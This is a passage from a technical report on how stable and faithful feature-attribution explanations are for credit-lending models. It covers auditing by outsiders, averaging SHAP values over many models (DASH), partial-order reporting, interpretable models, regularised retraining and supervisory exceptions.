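Attributions can also mislead an auditor who is looking for unequal results between groups. If zip code and income carried identical information, one model could use only zip code and another only income, and both could make the same decision about every applicant. An attribution audit would flag the first model and clear the second, although each group would get the same results from both. Comparing decisions between groups is therefore the more direct test of unequal results. Attributions are more relevant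 when the legal question is which inputs a lender used. That question may become more important in US lending now that Regulation B no longer treats a neutral practice as discriminatory because of its effects alone.

### What outsiders can check

Even the organisation using a model may lack full access to it or knowledge of how it works. Half of the UK firms in the 2024 survey told regulators that they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues link to the use of third-party models. The United Arab Emirates' central bank treats a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, accepts that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still expects banks to validate and monitor the models they buy. A bank that cannot retrain a vendor's model could ask the vendor to run the seed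 and resampling tests and share the results for each applicant in a test file.

A refused applicant sees only one decision and one explanation, and can check little beyond whether the facts it cites are right. A consumer group could collect many refusal letters and look for people with identical records who got different reasons. But a model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has over a billion possible combinations, so exact matches may be rare, and applicants who are only similar can legitimately get different reasons if the model treats them differently.

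An auditor who can submit test cases to the model can do more, but the work depends on the type of explanation. To check a counterfactual, the auditor makes the suggested change and sees whether the decision changes, which takes one query. Checking a SHAP value exactly against one reference person takes a query for every possible group of inputs, or about 1,000 queries for 10 inputs and a million for 20. The auditor can sample the groups instead, but if income and debt have nearly equal attributions, confirming which is larger may take a very large sample.

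The auditor also needs to know which baseline the bank used, because a different baseline can change the main reason given for a decision and lead the auditor to reject a correct explanation. Organisations can deliberately make explanations misleading, so the auditor needs some assurance that the model queried in the test is the one used to decide real applications.

No number of queries can show an auditor what would happen if the lender retrained the model. But the auditor can detect a sudden shift after an update by submitting a fixed file of test applicants to each new version and counting how often the reasons change while the decision stays the same. To find out whether the shift was due to chance, the auditor would still need the lender to retrain the old model on the old records, or to provide the records and code so the auditor could.

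## What would make explanations more reliable, and at what cost?

A lender can make its stated reasons more consistent across retraining, but every method has drawbacks, and some produce explanations that no longer describe the model that made the decision. The most complete remedy is probably to average many models and use that average both to decide and to explain. A less demanding one is to name both inputs when two have nearly equal influence on the deciding model's output.

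| Remedy | What becomes more consistent | Main cost | Describes the model that decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide with one model, explain with the average of many | Reasons | Training many models | Not always |
| Decide and explain with the average of many | Decisions and reasons | Running, validating and storing them all | Yes |
| Report close inputs together | The list of reasons | Less detail | Only if that model relied on all of them |
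| Use a simpler model | Nothing by itself | Sometimes accuracy | Yes |
| Train so that updates change the model less | Reasons, modestly | Possibly some accuracy | Yes |
| Save seeds and old models | Repeat calculations only | Storage | Yes |
| Check advice against retrained models | Advice, not reasons | Harder steps for applicants | Not applicable |

### Averaging attributions over many models

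DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) is a method that Caraker and colleagues developed. In its simplest form, a bank trains *M* models with different seeds, computes SHAP values for each and averages them. Accidents of training partly cancel out. With Δ and σ still standing for the average gap between two attributions and its standard deviation, the earlier flip-rate formula becomes

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right)$$

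In the earlier example with debt and income, Δ/σ was 0.33 and a single model had a flip rate of 37%. The formula gives a flip rate of 5% for an average of 25 models and 1% for an average of about 49. If two inputs are equally important on average, Δ is zero. Averaging then shrinks the gap in their measured importance, but the flip rate stays at 50% however many models the bank trains.

*The Attribution Impossibility* includes a test on simulated data with a correlation of 0.9. Averaging 25 models cut the flip rate for correlated inputs from 18.7% to 3.7%. More computation on a single model did not help. The rate was 18.8% with two methods that repeated the SHAP calculation on resampled data without retraining.

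### Is the zero flip rate real?

*The Attribution Impossibility* also reports a striking result for the two measures of tumour size in the breast cancer data, whose order was almost random in single models. The table compares the observed flip rates with the formula, using the paper's estimate of 0.15 for Δ/σ:

| Models averaged | Observed flip rate | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 44% |
| 5 | 44% | 37% |
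| 10 | 45% | 32% |
| 25 | 30% | 23% |
| 50 | 0% | 14% |

The researchers had trained only 50 models. If they drew each group from those 50 without repeats, every group of 50 contained the same models, so the averages could not differ. The paper does not describe the sampling, but this is the most likely explanation for the zero, since the paper's formula requires about 120 models to bring this pair down to 5%. A fair test would compare many separate groups of 50, and twenty groups would take 1,000 models.

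The same doubt applies to the simulated loan refusals. The paper reports that averaging made every applicant's main reason stable, but that experiment had only 25 models, enough for just one average of 25.

### Using more varied models

The full version of DASH goes further than changing the seed:

1. Train 200 models with randomly chosen settings, letting each tree use only 10% to 50% of the inputs.
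2. Discard the models that predict clearly worse than the best one.
3. From the rest, select up to 30 that rely on different inputs.
4. Average their SHAP values for each case.

Caraker and colleagues repeated each method 50 times and measured the average rank correlation between the resulting importance rankings:

| Data | One tuned model | 30 models with different seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
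| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

These repetitions used new seeds on fixed data, so the comparison with single models is fair. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of the best of 30 did not help. On the breast cancer data it lowered the correlation to 0.339, because the selected model varied so much between runs.

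However, the figures cover whole global rankings, and a refused applicant sees only the top few reasons. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the top five inputs overlapped between runs by 92% with plain seed averaging and 86% with DASH, a difference that could be due to chance. A bank could reasonably start with seed averaging, which is simpler. In the timed comparison, DASH took about three times as long as ordinary tuning and seed averaging about five times as long, partly because seed averaging computed SHAP values for more models.

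Averaging reduces variation from the data much less than variation from seeds and settings. In the experiment that crossed seven data samples with seven seeds, DASH cut variation from seeds and settings by 86%, but variation from the data by only 31%. All the models in one average learn from the same records, so any peculiarities in those records affect them all. Some of the remaining variation is desirable, because the reasons for decisions should change when the borrowers change.

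### When one model decides and the average explains

DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, which its developers present as an advantage. This is also the main objection to using DASH for individual decisions. Suppose a bank uses the model 10*a* to refuse an applicant, then explains the refusal with the average of 10*a* and 10*b*. Each input gets an attribution of -5, so the refusal letter lists both, although the bank's model never used *b*. A US lender could not defend that letter, because the reasons it gives must describe the factors the lender actually scored.

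An average can also be wrong in a subtler way. In the loan example, the original model ranked income (-0.225) ahead of debt (-0.175), while the first retrained model ranked debt (-0.19) ahead of income (-0.18). Their average ranks income (-0.2025) ahead of debt (-0.1825), which is the wrong main reason if the retrained model made the decision. The averaged contributions also add up to -0.385, whereas the gap between this applicant's score and the retrained model's average score is -0.37.

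The conflict disappears if the bank also decides with the average. Let *F* be the average of the scores from *M* models. If every model uses the same baseline, then

$$\phi_i(F) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_i(f_m)$$

The average of the SHAP values therefore equals the SHAP value of the averaged model used for the decision. Averaging the two loan models gives a score of 0.56 to people with a higher income and heavy debts, and still 0.20 to the refused applicant. Shapley's formula applied to this averaged model gives -0.2025 for income and -0.1825 for debt. These are the same figures as before, but they now faithfully describe the model behind the decision.

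This works only if the bank averages signed values for each applicant. *The Attribution Impossibility* defines its consensus with absolute values averaged over many people. That is fine for a global ranking, but it cannot show whether an input helped or hurt a particular applicant. The bank must also average the same model output that SHAP explains. If it instead combines yes-or-no decisions from each model, the equation no longer describes the final decision.

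Averaging models should not reduce accuracy much, because the squared error of an averaged prediction is never larger than the average squared error of the individual models. On the California data, Caraker and colleagues report an error of 0.450 for seed averaging and 0.452 for DASH, against 0.459 for one tuned model.

Averaging 25 boosted-tree models of 100 trees each takes only modest computing power, since together they amount to one model of 2,500 trees. Oversight is probably the larger burden, because the bank has to validate, monitor and store a much bigger model, and supervisors tend to treat complexity as a source of risk. Switching to the average would also change some decisions near the cut-off. The average of 25 models still depends on chance, with a flip rate of 5% in the example above.

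A bank could save on running costs by training one model to imitate the average prediction of several models, as Richman and Wüthrich did for premiums. But the bank would then be using the new model to make decisions, so it would need to test that model's attributions too.

### Reporting inputs together

A bank can report inputs as tied when it cannot rank them reliably. In the earlier example with identical inputs *a* and *b*, the two attributions added up to -10 in all three models, even though the split between them was arbitrary. Five interchangeable inputs can be ordered in 120 ways, and reporting them as tied omits only the choice among those orders.

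*The Attribution Impossibility* suggests a notice stating that income and debt-to-income ratio are "jointly the primary risk factors", and calls this wording compliant. No regulator has endorsed it. The wording seems specific enough because it names both factors, but listing "income too low" and "debts too high" as separate reasons is safer and tells the applicant more.

The bank should still check the attributions from the model used for the decision. If that model never used debt, a joint reason that included debt would be false, even if other models often used it. A group total can also hide opposite effects. If income raised an applicant's score by 0.10 and debt lowered it by 0.30, their total is -0.20, and a letter that named both would wrongly give income as a reason for the lower score.

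Laberge and others developed a more systematic version in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2023). They keep only the statements about attributions that hold in every model that predicts well enough. Where models disagree about two inputs, the inputs stay unranked, which gives a partial order instead of a full ranking. The two five-input models from the previous section agree on this much:

- Income and debt are the two main reasons, in no particular order.
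- Missed payments and time in job come next, in no particular order.
- Savings come last.

If the set includes the deciding model, every statement that holds for the whole set is true of that model. This is an advantage over an average, which may be true of none of the models. But a single exception rules out a statement, so few statements may remain if the set is large and varied. A bank could instead accept statements that hold for 95% of the models, but it would then have to check each one against the deciding model.

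In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), Donnelly and others resample the data many times, find all the models that fit each sample well, and record how important each input is in each model. This gives a range of plausible values for each input's importance instead of one number, and it accounts for chance in the data as well as in training. The ranges describe what the data support in general, so they could help a bank decide which inputs to trust, but they could not explain a particular refusal. Finding all the models that fit well is also practical only for simple models, such as small decision trees.

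### Interpretable models

In a 2019 paper that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite on inaccurate explanations, Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, people would do better to use a model they can read than to try to explain a complex one. She reasons that an explanation that matched a complex model everywhere could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

This argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which approximate the model. Exact SHAP values are not wrong in this sense, because they correctly divide one applicant's score among the inputs and apply only to that applicant. But they depend on a baseline and do not show how the inputs combine. Anyone can read both the score and how the inputs combine from the four-group loan table.

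Rudin also argues that people don't usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least for tables of meaningful inputs. The evidence includes a 2018 competition that the credit-scoring company FICO held on its home equity line of credit (HELOC) data. Rudin and Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that Rudin's team entered a readable model that was about as accurate as the complex ones they had tried.

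Supervisors are divided on whether complex models predict better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report the European Banking Authority's view that complex models may perform better but are harder to explain. They also cite a paper by Canada's OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, which says complex models are not always more accurate. One old competition cannot show which kind of model would predict better for a bank with different data. The bank can compare the best simple model it can build with the best complex one on its own recent loans, then judge whether any gain in accuracy justifies the loss of clarity.

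Even a readable model's explanations can change when the model is retrained. In the earlier regression example, two coefficients changed order in 36% of new samples when the inputs had a correlation of 0.9. Small decision trees may be even less stable. Meyer and colleagues retrained tree models on slightly altered HELOC data and found that explanations were generally much more consistent for random forests than for single decision trees, which are far easier to read.

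A simple model makes it easier for people to intervene. A developer can see that two inputs carry nearly the same information and remove one. The choice may still be somewhat arbitrary, but a person makes it once and can defend it, and explanations can no longer switch between the two inputs each time the model is updated. The removed input may have carried some useful information that the other lacks, so the bank should check whether accuracy falls.

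### Training that keeps explanations closer

Another approach is to keep one deciding model but train it so that updates change it less. Meyer and colleagues studied this for neural networks, starting with a mathematical limit on how far an update can move a network's parameters:

$$\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}} + C$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters before and after the update, *d* is the distance between the old and new training data, and *L* measures how sharply the original model responds to small changes in its inputs. The symbol γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and *C* is a constant that should be small. Quadrupling the weight decay would halve the main term if nothing else changed.

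The theory then gives an upper limit on how much a change in parameters can alter the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input. For a simple network, this limit is lower if the parameters are small and the activation function (the function each artificial neuron applies to its input) curves gently. The theory therefore supports using strong weight decay and smooth activation functions.

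The proof assumes that training on a given dataset always leads to one best model, so it leaves out the Rashomon set, a main reason attributions change. The experiments have a similar limit, because Meyer and colleagues started the original and retrained networks from the same random parameters. Their results cover changes in the data but not in the random seed.

In the most realistic test, they trained networks on World Health Organization data about life expectancy from before 2012, then retrained them on the full dataset. The table shows the average change in the gradients, how often SHAP gave the same top features with the same signs, and the retrained network's accuracy:

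| Training choice | Change in gradients | Same top features and signs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 0.295 | 19% | 93.7% |
| Weak weight decay (0.001) | 0.150 | 21% | 93.7% |
| Strong weight decay (0.01) | 0.003 | 29% | 92.5% |
| Weak weight decay, smoother activation | 0.076 | 28% | 92.6% |

Strong weight decay reduced the change in gradients by 99%, but the SHAP lists still differed in 71% of cases. One likely reason is that weight decay shrinks the gradients, so they change by smaller amounts even if their order changes almost as often. The SHAP method also relied on sampling, so random variation from the sampling may account for some of the differences.

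The choice of explanation method had a larger effect. SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over many slightly altered copies of a case, gave the same top features and signs in at least 90% of cases on all three of the study's datasets. On the HELOC data, SHAP did so in 19% of cases for the top three features. But SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in each feature and does not divide the score among the features, so it may not identify the reasons a lender has to give. Meyer and colleagues did not test whether SmoothGrad's explanations were more faithful.

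They also recommend fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the old network on the new data instead of starting again. On the life expectancy data with weak weight decay, fine-tuning moved the parameters less than half as far as retraining did (1.53 compared with 3.50), but the gradients changed almost as much (0.122 compared with 0.150). Fine-tuning also keeps any arbitrary choices from the first training run.

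The results for tree models were mixed. Stronger regularisation, which penalises complexity, made SHAP explanations of XGBoost models more consistent but had unpredictable effects on LIME explanations. A bank that uses boosted trees therefore has less evidence to guide it, although it can easily test several settings on its own data. With all of these methods, the bank explains the model that makes the decisions, so they do not create the conflict that DASH does.

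### Saving seeds and old models

An archive of old models has the same limit as a fixed seed: it makes an explanation reproducible but no less dependent on chance.

Saving the trained model is more reliable than saving only the seed and data, because a software update can change the result of the same training run. The archive should also include the baseline, the applicant's inputs as the model received them, and the attribution software with its settings. A bank that bases each decision on 25 models has to keep all 25.

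### Checking advice against several models

A bank that gives advice separately from the reasons for its decision can make the advice more robust by suggesting only steps that would lead to approval under nearly all of several retrained models.

The loan example has four versions of the model, including the original:

| Suggested step | Original | Retrained versions | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
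| Raise income | 0.60 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.60 | 3 of 4 |
| Clear debts | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 | 4 of 4 |

Income was the main reason for the original refusal, so the letter should state that. But clearing the debts is the more reliable step, and the bank should recommend it if the applicant could realistically do it. Four models are enough to illustrate this, but a real check would need more.

Methods that search for robust counterfactuals automate this kind of choice. As the earlier experiments showed, they often require larger changes, which some applicants will be unable to make. The bank may have no reliable advice for those applicants.

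### Accepting less explainable models

Supervisors could instead adopt the exception that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose for complex models that clearly outperform simpler ones. Developers would first have to show how much better the complex model performs in varied conditions. The proposal is not Bank for International Settlements policy.

The supervisor would also consider how risky the use is. Besides frequent testing, the authors suggest these safeguards:

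- stronger risk management, data governance and human oversight
- monitoring of the model's outputs
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions
- readiness to withdraw a high-impact model quickly if its performance proves faulty

For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit the exception to certain kinds of loan, or set a stricter minimum for the result.

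The argument against a ban is that it could stop banks and insurers from managing risk and serving customers better. This is persuasive for models that detect fraud or forecast losses, where no customer depends on the model's reasons, but weaker for loan refusals. A circuit breaker responds to unusual outputs, so it can miss a model that gives arbitrary reasons while its predictions remain excellent. Human oversight would help only if the reviewer could check whether the stated reasons were right.

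Consumer law would also still apply if a supervisor granted an exception from its standards, so the exception would not protect a US lender that could not identify why its model produced a refusal.
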